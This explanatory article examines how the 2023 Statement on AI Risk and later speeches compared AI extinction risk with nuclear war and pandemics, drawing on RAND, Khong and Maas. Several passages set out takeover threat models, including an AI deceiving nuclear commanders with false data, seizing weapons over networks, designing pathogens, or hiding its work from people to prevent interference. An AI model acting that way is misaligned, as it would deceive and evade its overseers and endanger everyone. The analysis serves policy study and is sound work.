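# Comparisons with nuclear war and pandemics in official talk of AI extinction risk

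## What kinds of comparison were made between AI and earlier dangers?

Extinction risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that humanity dies out because of advanced AI. Most accounts of it focus on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. People might lose control of such a system, or somebody might use one to make a weapon that kills everyone. An epidemic that killed half of humanity would be a catastrophe but not extinction, because four billion people would still be alive. "Existential risk", the most common term in official papers, is broader and usually covers both extinction and a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

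Senior officials rarely mentioned the risk of extinction from AI before spring 2023. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement, signed by hundreds of scientists and executives, that placed this risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Within five months the UN Secretary-General, the President of the European Commission and the British prime minister had cited the statement. Each also proposed a new institution modelled on either the International Atomic Energy Agency or the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

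### Official talk before May 2023

In October 2016 the White House published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Long extracts appear in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that works on the risk. The White House report described a danger that machines designing ever better machines might escape human control and leave people "extinct at worst". It nevertheless concluded that concern about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy", and gave two reasons. Private-sector experts thought that general AI, as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, was at least decades away. The right policies for the near and medium term were also almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were sound. Those policies were to deal with today's security,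 privacy and safety problems and to fund some long-range research.

The argument about policy explains the silence better than the argument about dates. If no decision depends on whether a danger is real, an official gains nothing by bringing it up and may look foolish. Several outside bodies that wrote to the White House that year would have encouraged that worry. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, thought doomsday scenarios belonged in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs. AAAI, the field's main professional society, reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence.

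Britain's position in early 2023 was similar. On 29 March, ministers presented Parliament with a policy white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023). Its foreword is about growth, jobs and better public services, and the harms it lists are to physical and mental health and to national security. Existential risk from general AI comes up in a box about a proposed central unit that would track dangers no single regulator covered. The box gives it as an example of a "high impact but low probability" risk, next to AI's possible effects on biosecurity, and adds that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. Even so, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk called the mention "encouraging", which suggests that people in the field had come to expect little. The two governments' papers treat extinction as something to monitor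 and do not place it alongside nuclear war, but they cannot establish what officials everywhere were saying.

### Priority, institution and pathway

The comparisons that followed make claims of three kinds, and people often treat them as one.

A comparison of priority is a claim about how much attention a danger deserves. The standard example is the 2023 statement. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* quotes its signatories, who wanted work against extinction from AI to be "a global priority" alongside work on pandemics and nuclear war, which governments already take seriously. That claim can be right even if AI does not resemble a bomb or a virus. Supporting it requires some idea of how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, and whether effort now would reduce it. The likelihood is poorly known. Forecasters often put the chance that AI causes extinction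 by 2100 at between 0 and 10 per cent, a range wide enough to include people who would do nothing about the risk as well as those who would drop everything else to work on it.

Listing dangers together is a weaker comparison than ranking them equally, because a reader can accept the list and still think one danger far more pressing than another. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review of what might end humanity, lists AI with nuclear weapons and engineered biology as threats that people have created for themselves.

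An institutional model is an existing body or programme that somebody proposes to copy. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to the US Senate in May 2023 as a precedent for regulating AI. The IAEA is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that dates from 1957. It promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, and its inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

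The other favourite model was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN's meteorological and environmental bodies set up in 1988. Its scientists assess published research on climate change and report to governments. The panel does no research of its own and has no power to inspect anyone. An AI agency based on the first model would need inspectors and some right of entry, while one based on the IPCC would need authors to write its reports. The 2023 statement does not mention climate change, but politicians could use the panel as a model without believing that AI and climate change had much in common.

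One kind of comparison concerns causal pathways, the ways in which AI could itself bring about an older danger. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied these pathways with an engineer and a mathematician, and described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, leaving aside whether it would want to.

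The team considered nuclear war the least plausible route to extinction. Even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely leave survivors, because there are so many people spread so widely. The team was more worried about disease. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. But the team thought that a combination of designed pathogens could kill nearly everyone it reached, though it would be hard to reach communities that shut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, but a few hundred megatons of far more potent greenhouse gases, which industry already knows how to make, could. In every case the AI would also need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of the physical systems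 involved, human help or at least human ignorance for long enough, and the ability to keep operating once society had stopped maintaining it.

### Why evidence for one kind does not carry over

Vermeer found that nuclear war, which the 2023 statement mentions, is a poor means of extinction, and that climate change, which it omits, might cause extinction if brought about deliberately. Neither result counts against the signatories, because they were not claiming that AI would kill people *by means of* nuclear war. For the same reason, the statement is not evidence that AI will start a nuclear exchange.

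Closing off the familiar pathways to extinction also does not settle the question of priority. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to Vermeer's team, argues that loss of control is the decisive event. An AI that ruled people could make some of them kill the others, with simple weapons if necessary, and would not need to hurry. The objection has force against any method that starts from a list of known weapons, but it assumes the most disputed point, that an AI could gain such control and keep it.

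Evidence of a real pathway to harm may still fall well short of showing a risk of extinction. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that current models already make biological weapons more likely, and that safety assessments have relied too heavily on the assumption that developing them takes hands-on skill that can't be written down. Their counterexample is a Norwegian ultranationalist who managed complex chemical syntheses and built an explosive. If they are right, governments have good reason to restrict what models will explain about dangerous biology. It would take separate arguments to show that AI could cause human extinction, or that it should be overseen by an international inspectorate like the International Atomic Energy Agency.

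The existence of an institution to govern a technology is not a reliable sign of how dangerous that technology is. Röhrlich points out that states founded the International Telegraph Union in 1865 because messages crossed borders, not because anyone thought the telegraph was deadly. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he wanted to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, but he also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable, draw public attention to its peaceful uses and shape the order forming around it. An agency for AI might be worth having even if there were no risk of extinction. If the risk were high, an agency might still fail because states would not agree to it or because its inspectors would have nothing to count.

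### What leaders do with an analogy

Leaders who cite historical precedents may be using them to reach a decision or to justify one they have already made. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong (1992) studied this question in the American decisions of 1965 to intervene in Vietnam, using interviews with senior officials and newly declassified documents. Three precedents mattered most: Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938; Korea, where American troops repelled a communist invasion in 1950; and Dien Bien Phu, the 1954 siege that ended French power in Indochina. Khong concluded that officials did use these precedents to reason about Vietnam, and that the precedents can explain the choices they made.

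Khong argues that analogies help leaders in six ways. Leaders use them to define a situation, judge the stakes and find a remedy, and then to predict whether that remedy will succeed, judge whether it is morally right and identify its dangers. Officials who had Munich in mind saw aggression in Vietnam and thought that yielding would lead to another world war. The Korean War led officials to think that troops would work, but also that China might enter the war if America pushed too hard. Those who thought of Dien Bien Phu expected defeat. Khong used cognitive psychology to explain why leaders so often choose bad analogies, arguing that they rely on superficial similarities and keep using an analogy after the facts contradict it.

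The nuclear comparison does some of the six jobs much better than others. Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many of them treat that history as the best available precedent for conveying stakes on a global scale. It is less reliable for defining the situation, since scholars tend to agree that competition over a technology used across the economy is not, as a whole, an arms race. It readily suggests international inspection as a remedy but is a poor guide to whether inspection would succeed, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Its moral lesson is awkward because the nuclear order permits a few states what it denies to the rest, and critics make the same complaint about plans to keep advanced AI within a club of rich countries. The comparison works well as a source of warnings.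 The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, America's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, as a scheme to preserve American dominance, and a plan for AI that froze one country's lead could meet a similar response.

Showing that computer chips are unlike uranium weakens a prediction about inspection but does not affect the claim about the stakes, and persuading an audience that the stakes are equal does not make inspection work. Hatz goes further and argues that some uses of the analogy benefit from the differences, since it is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair defense of scholars, who have room to explain where the likeness ends, but a minister who makes the comparison in one sentence of a speech usually lacks that room.

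Khong's method is of limited use here. Khong could compare what officials said in public with what they had written to one another in private. A speech alone is not enough to show whether the speaker arrived at a policy by thinking about nuclear weapons or chose the comparison afterwards to promote the policy.

### How metaphors affect policy

The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* (2023), by the AI law scholar Matthijs Maas, looks at metaphors more broadly. It follows them through five stages: the invention of a technology, the study of its effects, the choice of which effects reach the regulators' agenda, the framing of policy, and the work of legislatures and courts. One example is the American military's habit of calling the internet a "space", another domain of war alongside land, sea and air. Maas connects this metaphor with a larger military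 role in cybersecurity and with the creation of US Cyber Command.

Maas catalogued 55 analogies for AI, including nuclear weapons, electricity, a brain, a slave, a parrot and a blurry copy of the web. Each directs attention to different problems. Making Science Public (2025), a blog post on how the metaphors have shifted, reports dozens of new papers on the subject since then. Maas considers analogies more or less suitable for a purpose rather than simply wrong. The danger is using one without noticing, because the speaker then forgets that others were available, misses traits the new technology has, or credits it with traits it lacks.

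According to Maas, proposals for an IAEA or an IPCC for AI often implicitly compare AI with nuclear technology or climate change. Listeners then form impressions about which problems need global governance, whether a new organisation is necessary and whether states could create one, even though nobody has argued for these conclusions. This is probably the main reason speakers so easily mix claims about institutions with claims about priority.

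It is less certain how strongly a metaphor affects opinion. Maas cites a 2011 experiment in which people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured law-and-order measures, while people who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to policies resembling public health. Most of the "virus" group still favoured law and order, though by a smaller majority. The experiment was about crime, and it did not test ministers, who have advisers and budgets. If it is any guide to how ministers respond, a new metaphor changes some minds but leaves most people with the remedy they already preferred.

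## Why did the 2023 statement name pandemics and nuclear war?

The 2023 statement reads, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." The preamble on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* page says that experts, journalists and politicians were already discussing many dangers from AI, but that it could be "difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe ones. The Center published the statement to make that easier and to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those dangers seriously.

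A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Suppose ten researchers share a laboratory, and eight of them privately fear that AI could wipe out humanity but keep quiet because the others might laugh. If a colleague polled the ten and told each the result in private, all eight would learn that they were in the majority. But none would know whether the others had heard, so the first to speak would still risk being laughed at. Reading the result aloud at a meeting would remove that doubt, and so does a public list of names.

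David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher who says he initiated the statement, told a committee of Canada's House of Commons that extinction from AI had been "a taboo topic" for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they talked about it (openparliament.ca). *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) quoted Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed such fears only in private. Both men were promoting the statement, and neither said how many people had kept quiet. But Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work on neural networks, had left Google the month the statement was released in order to speak more freely, and if he felt constrained, junior researchers probably did too.

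### The pause letter and the signatories

Two months earlier, in March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders had signed a longer appeal, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. They asked laboratories to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. They argued that society had paused other potentially catastrophic technologies and could do so again. The May statement, by contrast, lists dangers that people still live with.

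Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the pause letter, but few people at the leading AI laboratories did. OpenAI's Sam Altman complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". He then signed the May statement, which hardly had more nuance, as Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) observed. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed it. The most likely explanation is that a laboratory head who signed the pause letter would have had to stop training large models or explain why not, while the May statement did not require Altman to change his plans.

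The Center first showed the statement to Hinton and a few other well-known experts, and it then spread to employees of the big laboratories. Roose reported more than 350 signatures on the first day, and TIME's *Dan Hendrycks* later put the number above 500. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, signed both documents. Professors at Chinese universities also signed the statement, as did several people who knew the older dangers well. Angela Kane was a former UN High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, and the climate scientist Alan Robock had spent much of his career studying nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. Their signatures supported the comparison in a way Altman's could not, because they did not run AI companies and had reason to resent a frivolous use of their subject.

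No leader of Meta signed the statement. The best-known absentee was Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. Sara Hooker, who ran the research lab Cohere for AI, also declined. In The Logic's *Cohere for AI head urges a more serious discussion on AI risk* (2023), Hooker said one reason was the statement's brevity, arguing that a technical field should be capable of more than something a panellist could recite in full.

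### Separate arguments for the two comparisons

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) is headlined "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". This is a stronger claim than the signatories made, since they agreed only that both risks should be among the world's priorities. In the text, Hendrycks argues for the comparison with nuclear war in one way and the comparison with pandemics in another.

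He used pandemics to argue for preparing early. They "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", he said, and it was not too early to set up institutions so that AI did not catch people off guard in the same way. The reasoning is sound to the extent that public inattention is no evidence that a danger is small. But it would support preparing for any neglected danger, even an imaginary one, so it cannot show that extinction from AI is a real possibility.

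Hendrycks also thought that AI might cause a pandemic. In an email to CBS that Bova reported, he listed ways AI could do society-wide harm, including its use to make biological weapons deadlier than natural diseases. The May sentence does not include this causal link, but a reader who knew Hendrycks's views could easily read it in.

Cooperation on nuclear risk served as evidence that governments can act. Hendrycks said that "the world has successfully cooperated to mitigate risks related to nuclear war" and that AI needed the same level of effort. The review *Extinction of the human species* partly supports him. It reports that the world's stock of warheads fell from more than 70,000 in the 1980s to about 12,500 in 2023, but it also describes rising tension between the nuclear powers and the lapse of important treaties, so "successfully" is somewhat overstated.

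Hendrycks also wanted people to discuss AI in the way that nuclear scientists had discussed their work before anyone built the atomic bomb. This fits awkwardly with the praise for cooperation, because nearly all of that cooperation came after the bomb had destroyed two cities. The scientists' early conversations achieved much less. The organisers of the pause letter had drawn on the same history. Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, discussed the relevance of the Franck Report and the Szilárd petition, in which scientists on the American bomb project urged restraint in the summer of 1945. The United States bombed Hiroshima within weeks. The failure of these early warnings is a more relevant precedent for extinction risk than the later cooperation, because nobody would be left to cooperate after an extinction.

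### The omission of climate change

Critics noticed at once that the list did not include climate change. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, observed that catastrophic climate change "has very likely already begun". The Canadian writer Stephen Downes called climate change "notable in its absence" and suspected that the drafters had publicity in mind. In *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the research group Rethink Priorities analysed answers from a survey of the public. It found that 36 per cent of those who disagreed with the statement said other problems mattered more, and climate change was a common example. The climate campaigner Bill McKibben nevertheless signed the statement, as did Robock.

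The Center's preamble and press release do not explain why the statement left out climate change, but people who discussed it online guessed at the organisers' motives. Several thought the choice was tactical. In the United States, they reasoned, a comparison with climate change would lead people on the left to think the signatories did not care enough about the climate, and people on the right to think AI risk was just as political. One commenter thought nuclear weapons and dangerous biology were more like AI because relatively few people control them, daily life does not depend on them, and they can go wrong suddenly.

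Other commenters considered leaving out climate change a mistake. One said it gave the statement a right-wing tinge. Another argued that climate change was the one major risk the world was handling well, so a promise to treat AI like pandemics and nuclear war was not very reassuring.

A drafter might also have left climate change out because it is unlikely to cause extinction. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill both put the direct risk very low, according to *Extinction of the human species*, although the climate researcher Luke Kemp and colleagues call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". But that reasoning would probably have excluded nuclear war too.

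### What the sentence leaves open

The statement's main verb is "should be", so the signatories were making a recommendation, not a prediction. They implied that the risk is greater than zero, but one signatory might have put it at one in a thousand and another at one in two. "Alongside" groups AI with the other dangers without making them equal, and "such as" makes pandemics and nuclear war examples from a longer list. The word "extinction" applies only to AI. Pandemics and nuclear war are "societal-scale risks", so a person could sign without believing that either might kill everyone.

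DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted on the day of the statement's release that it did not specify the risks, their severity, the remedy or who should be responsible for it. Freethink's *If we’re going to label AI an “extinction risk”* criticized "a generic sense of alarm" with no specific pathway to extinction. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Goudarzi (2023) objected to the silence about responsibility, arguing that AI is not a natural disaster like a tsunami and that its makers could stop if they were so frightened.

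Hendrycks left these things out on purpose. He told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. CJR's *Q&A* (2023) gave the same explanation more bluntly, saying that the signatories kept to 22 words because they did not necessarily agree on what the threat might look like or how to stop it.

The best evidence of how far the signatories disagreed is *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier. Two days after the statement appeared, Schneier wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had signed because he would put pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI "in the same bucket", as risks to take seriously but not panic over. Spending as much effort on AI as on future pandemics also seemed to him "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid attention to the word "extinction" rather than the comparison.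 Scott Niekum, a computer scientist who also signed, told NPR (2023) that the threats ranged from near-term effects on minorities to long-term catastrophe. At the other extreme, Krueger (2026) wrote in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* that extinction could be more likely than not.

So the comparison helped to bring in at least one person who rejected the main claim. This widened the coalition but made the statement less useful for creating common knowledge, because no one could be sure what the signatories had agreed to. The list of names is strong evidence that many experts wanted governments to take AI seriously, but weaker evidence of how many thought it might kill everyone.

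Lazar and colleagues argued that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They considered both pandemics and nuclear war urgent in May 2023, because a pandemic was still under way and Russia's war in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat. They said that executives who signed the statement should shut down their data centres if they believed that existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. But Lazar and colleagues suspected that most signatories thought the danger was distant, in which case the harms that AI was already doing should come first.

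Even if the danger is distant, it doesn't follow that work on it can wait. Preparation can take years, which was the point of Hendrycks's remark about COVID-19, and governments can work on present harms at the same time. The guess about timing is also dated. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported that researchers at Anthropic had publicly acknowledged some chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade, although that year's International AI Safety Report found that systems at the time could not cause a loss of human control. The half of the dilemma that concerns executives is harder to answer, because those who now think the danger is near are still building the technology.

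### Can nuclear war or a pandemic cause extinction?

Nuclear war could kill more people than any event in history, mostly through hunger. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. A rival group of modellers expects less soot and a milder outcome. Even the higher figure would leave about three billion people alive. The review concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would badly weaken humanity's ability to survive later disasters.

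Natural diseases look even less capable of causing human extinction. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population. Epidemics that Europeans carried to the Americas in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries killed about 90 per cent of the indigenous population, but the survivors' descendants still live there. Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh, who wrote the review, knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of extinction.

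Researchers differ on the risk from engineered diseases. One pair in the review called the likelihood that they would cause extinction "extremely low" without ruling it out, whereas Ord put the risk this century at 1 in 30, a figure that also covers a permanent collapse of civilisation. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life. Such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

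The US government commissioned its own comparison after Congress passed a law on global catastrophic risk in 2022. The RAND Corporation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) examined six dangers, including climate change and the three in the 2023 statement.

| Danger | Most significant consequence | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Worsens other catastrophic risks, destabilises society, may disempower people | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |
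| Nuclear war | Billions of deaths, with ecological damage that could cause extinction | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones |
| Pandemic | Mass illness and death | Human behaviour raises it, while science may reduce the severity | Strong for natural outbreaks, weak for accidents and engineered pathogens |
| Climate change | Death, disruption and damaged ecosystems | Less than 1 per cent for warming above 4°C | Good for near-term temperatures, weaker for later decades |

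Willis and colleagues mention extinction under nuclear war but not under AI, where the worst outcome they list is disempowerment. A reader of the 2023 statement would expect the opposite. Their account also conflicts with RAND's later work.

### RAND's 2025 report

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Michael Vermeer's team tested whether AI could kill everyone through nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. The Sociable quotes the report at length in *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The team identified three ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons. A government could build AI into its decisions about launching them. An AI could deceive the people in charge, either with propaganda that made a strike seem necessary or with false technical data. Or it could take control of the weapons through computer networks.

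None of this affected the team's conclusion, because the weapons themselves limit the damage. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that an AI could aim at the areas with the most fuel to burn and still produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs. There are also too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. The same reasoning would hold for a war that humans started, so it counts against the sentence about extinction in the 2024 assessment. However, that sentence appears in a summary of worst consequences and says only that ecological damage "could" cause extinction, while Vermeer's team examined whether it would.

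The team was less sure about disease. It could not rule out disease as a route to extinction, but could not say whether it was a likely one. An AI would have to hunt down the last isolated communities, and by then the power stations and data centres it depended on would almost certainly be failing for lack of staff. The team called the greenhouse-gas scenario "a true extinction threat", but it was unclear what AI would contribute to it.

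Assessing the dangers separately probably understates each one. The report acknowledges that a less lethal pathogen could cause extinction if somebody also fired nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres, and that a small group of survivors would be more vulnerable to the next disaster. Even so, the team thought extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless an actor intentionally sought it.

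### Are the listed dangers like AI?

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that loss of control matters more than any particular weapon, and asked why a future AI would restrict itself to the three methods RAND had chosen. It argued that conquerors seldom need to kill many people. The Netherlands, for example, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of the country's nine million inhabitants. A commenter on the reply answered that a rogue AI would still have a limited set of tools, and that critics ought to name one RAND had missed. Both have a point, but the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country, and the example does not explain how an AI would acquire the equivalent.

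RAND's finding about intention supports the Observatory's side more than it first appears. Some people would survive a nuclear war or a pandemic in large part because wars end and viruses do not search for the people they missed. An AI with a goal could keep going, even if that goal was not extinction. In the scenario ÓhÉigeartaigh describes as most directly linked to extinction, a highly capable system changes the Earth's environment for some purpose of its own, and people die because their survival plays no part in its plans. Vermeer's team held that nobody could cause extinction through greenhouse gases by accident, since anyone doing so would have to hide the work from other people. But an AI might hide its work merely to prevent interference.

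Some researchers think the comparison misleads in the other direction, by making people expect a sudden disaster. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux, who also worked on the 2024 assessment, describes people gradually losing the ability to direct their own lives as AI comes to shape every option they have. There might be no "clear, dramatic moment" when this happened, and the change could feel like a convenience. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2024 essay *Today's AI Threat* proposed nuclear winter as a better comparison than nuclear war, because the harm spreads through connected systems in ways that are hard to predict. Gradual loss of control is different from extinction, but a government watching only for a sudden disaster could miss either.

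None of these differences settles whether AI deserves as much attention as nuclear war. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war has a one in ten chance of happening this century and would kill five billion people, while AI has a one in a hundred chance of killing all eight billion. The expected deaths are 500 million from nuclear war and 80 million from AI, so nuclear war ranks first. If the chance for AI is also one in ten, its expected deaths rise to 800 million and AI ranks first. Nobody knows which chance to use for AI. According to Axios, Hinton's estimate is 10 to 20 per cent, but he calls all such figures wild guesses. LeCun considers doom from AI "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust".

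The sum also leaves out everybody who would have been born later. People who count future generations regard extinction as far worse than a war that leaves three billion people to rebuild, and for them even a small chance of extinction may outweigh a large chance of such a war. Krueger no longer lists the danger alongside others. In January 2026 he called preventing extinction an "overriding priority", arguing that every other effort at resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. He said the main step had to be an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

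## How did leaders use the comparison in their speeches in 2023?

The signatories of the 2023 statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI deserved priority alongside work on pandemics and nuclear war. Many politicians and journalists went further and said AI was as great a threat as nuclear war, a claim for which the signatories had offered no evidence. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, quoted the statement exactly in one speech and made the stronger claim a week later.

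### Hawley's printing press and atom bomb

American senators were comparing AI with nuclear weapons two weeks before the statement appeared. On 16 May 2023, a Senate subcommittee heard from Sam Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the industry. In his opening remarks, Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would be like the printing press, which spread knowledge and gave ordinary people more liberty, or "more like the atom bomb", a huge breakthrough whose terrible consequences "continue to haunt us to this day" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). Hawley thought nobody in the room knew, because the answer depended on what Americans did with the technology.

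In that statement Hawley cited no expert on the danger, mentioned neither extinction nor pandemics, and proposed no institution. The bomb stood for any powerful invention that people come to regret, which is why he could pair it with the printing press. The comparison conveyed that the subject was serious, but his questions to the witnesses were about other things. He asked whether companies or foreign governments could use language models to predict public opinion and then steer voters, and whether AI trained on personal data would become far better at holding people's attention. The full title of a press release from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), mentions election integrity and company liability but not the bomb.

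Gizmodo's *Sen. Josh Hawley Says AI Could Be the Next Printing Press* reported that Lindsey Graham, another Republican, also invoked the atomic bomb, although all three witnesses played down doomsday scenarios. Altman preferred the other comparison in Hawley's question, saying that AI could be "a printing press moment".

Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat chairing the hearing, then read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus objected that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman then said that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world". Two weeks later he signed a statement that used the word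 "extinction". The exchange supports the Center for AI Safety's view that people found the worst risks hard to talk about, since Blumenthal suggested that a statement about humanity's survival might be about jobs.

The witnesses also suggested existing institutions as models. Marcus wanted something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, but devoted to AI safety. Altman cited the IAEA as a precedent. He thought an international scheme could work because few firms made competitive chips and the United States had power over those firms, so other countries would have to cooperate with standards that America set. Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, set aside the CERN and nuclear examples because government had been involved in that work "from day one".

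### From priority to equivalence

The stronger claim was in circulation on 30 May, the day the statement came out, rather than developing gradually as one leader repeated another. The Center for AI Safety headed its press release that day with a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". Newspapers made similar comparisons in their headlines. Business Insider ran Gendron's *AI poses 'extinction' risk comparable to nuclear war* (2023), the Financial Times ran Criddle's *AI executives warn its threat to humanity rivals ‘pandemics and nuclear war’* (2023), and The Spokesman-Review in Spokane ran *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’ on par with nukes, tech leaders say* (2023).

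Sunak's remarks over the next two weeks were closer to these headlines than to the statement. He said people would be concerned by reports of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars" and that he wanted to reassure them (STV News, *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*). On 7 June he told Sky News in Washington that AI's creators had talked about risks "on a scale on parallel with nuclear war and pandemics". He also said in the interview that he would not get into "the business of scaremongering people" (McGrath, 2023, *Experts say AI could pose same risks as nuclear war and pandemics*).

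Five days later Sunak appeared at London Tech Week with Demis Hassabis, who had signed the statement. *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* (Hughes, 2023) reports that somebody asked Sunak whether he believed there was an existential risk. He talked about jobs, misuse, and systems with abilities their makers did not foresee. He then mentioned "very significant risks that some would call existential" and that others would put alongside pandemics or nuclear war, attributing these views to other people instead of giving his own.

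On the same day, 12 June, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told a press briefing in New York that alarm bells about generative AI were deafening, and loudest from the developers who had designed it. He said these scientists and experts had called AI an existential threat to humanity "on a par with the risk of nuclear ..." (UN transcript, *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*).

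The Statement on AI Risk recommended making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, but Guterres reported that experts had declared AI a threat equal to nuclear war. He also left out pandemics. His wording is close to that of an article in The Spokesman-Review, which uses both "on par" and "existential threat to humanity", so he or a speechwriter may have relied on press coverage. Pandemics and nuclear war have little in common except their scale, so a list with both suggests a general class of very large dangers, while nuclear war alone brings to mind weapons, treaties and inspectors.

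"On a par" could mean that the two threats are equally likely, equally deadly or equally deserving of attention. The signatories agreed only to the last. As a claim about deaths, the phrase understates their fear of extinction, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. Most listeners would miss these distinctions and conclude that experts think AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

Guterres attributed the comparison to experts and added only that "we must take those warnings seriously". Reporters were less careful with the attribution. Massoud's *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'* began by saying that Guterres himself had warned of the threat, and mentioned the experts only further down. A reader who stopped at the first sentence would have wrongly thought that Guterres had judged the relative risk himself.

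Immediately afterwards, Guterres said that the new technology "must not distract us" from the damage digital technology was already doing. He had called the briefing to launch a policy paper on lies and hatred online, whose main proposal was a voluntary code of conduct for governments, platforms and advertisers. The nuclear comparison took up one sentence near the start. It may have drawn press attention to a drier subject, but it did not strengthen the case for the code.

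When an Al Jazeera reporter asked for his own assessment, Guterres left out the comparison and said the central problem was "the possible removal of human agency". He also said AI might become a monster that nobody could control. That worry is closer to what many researchers fear than nuclear war is.

The stronger wording, "on par with nuclear war", is still in use. It appears in large type in ControlAI's *Top AI experts say AI poses an extinction risk*, directly above the sentence that the experts signed. ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

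### Why Guterres favoured an atomic agency

When an Associated Press reporter asked whether the UN would bring world leaders together to discuss AI, Guterres said he would be "favourable to the idea" of an agency inspired by the IAEA. Answering a follow-up question, he added that only member states could create one, but that the IAEA had the advantage of being "a very solid, knowledge-based institution" with "some regulatory functions", though limited ones.

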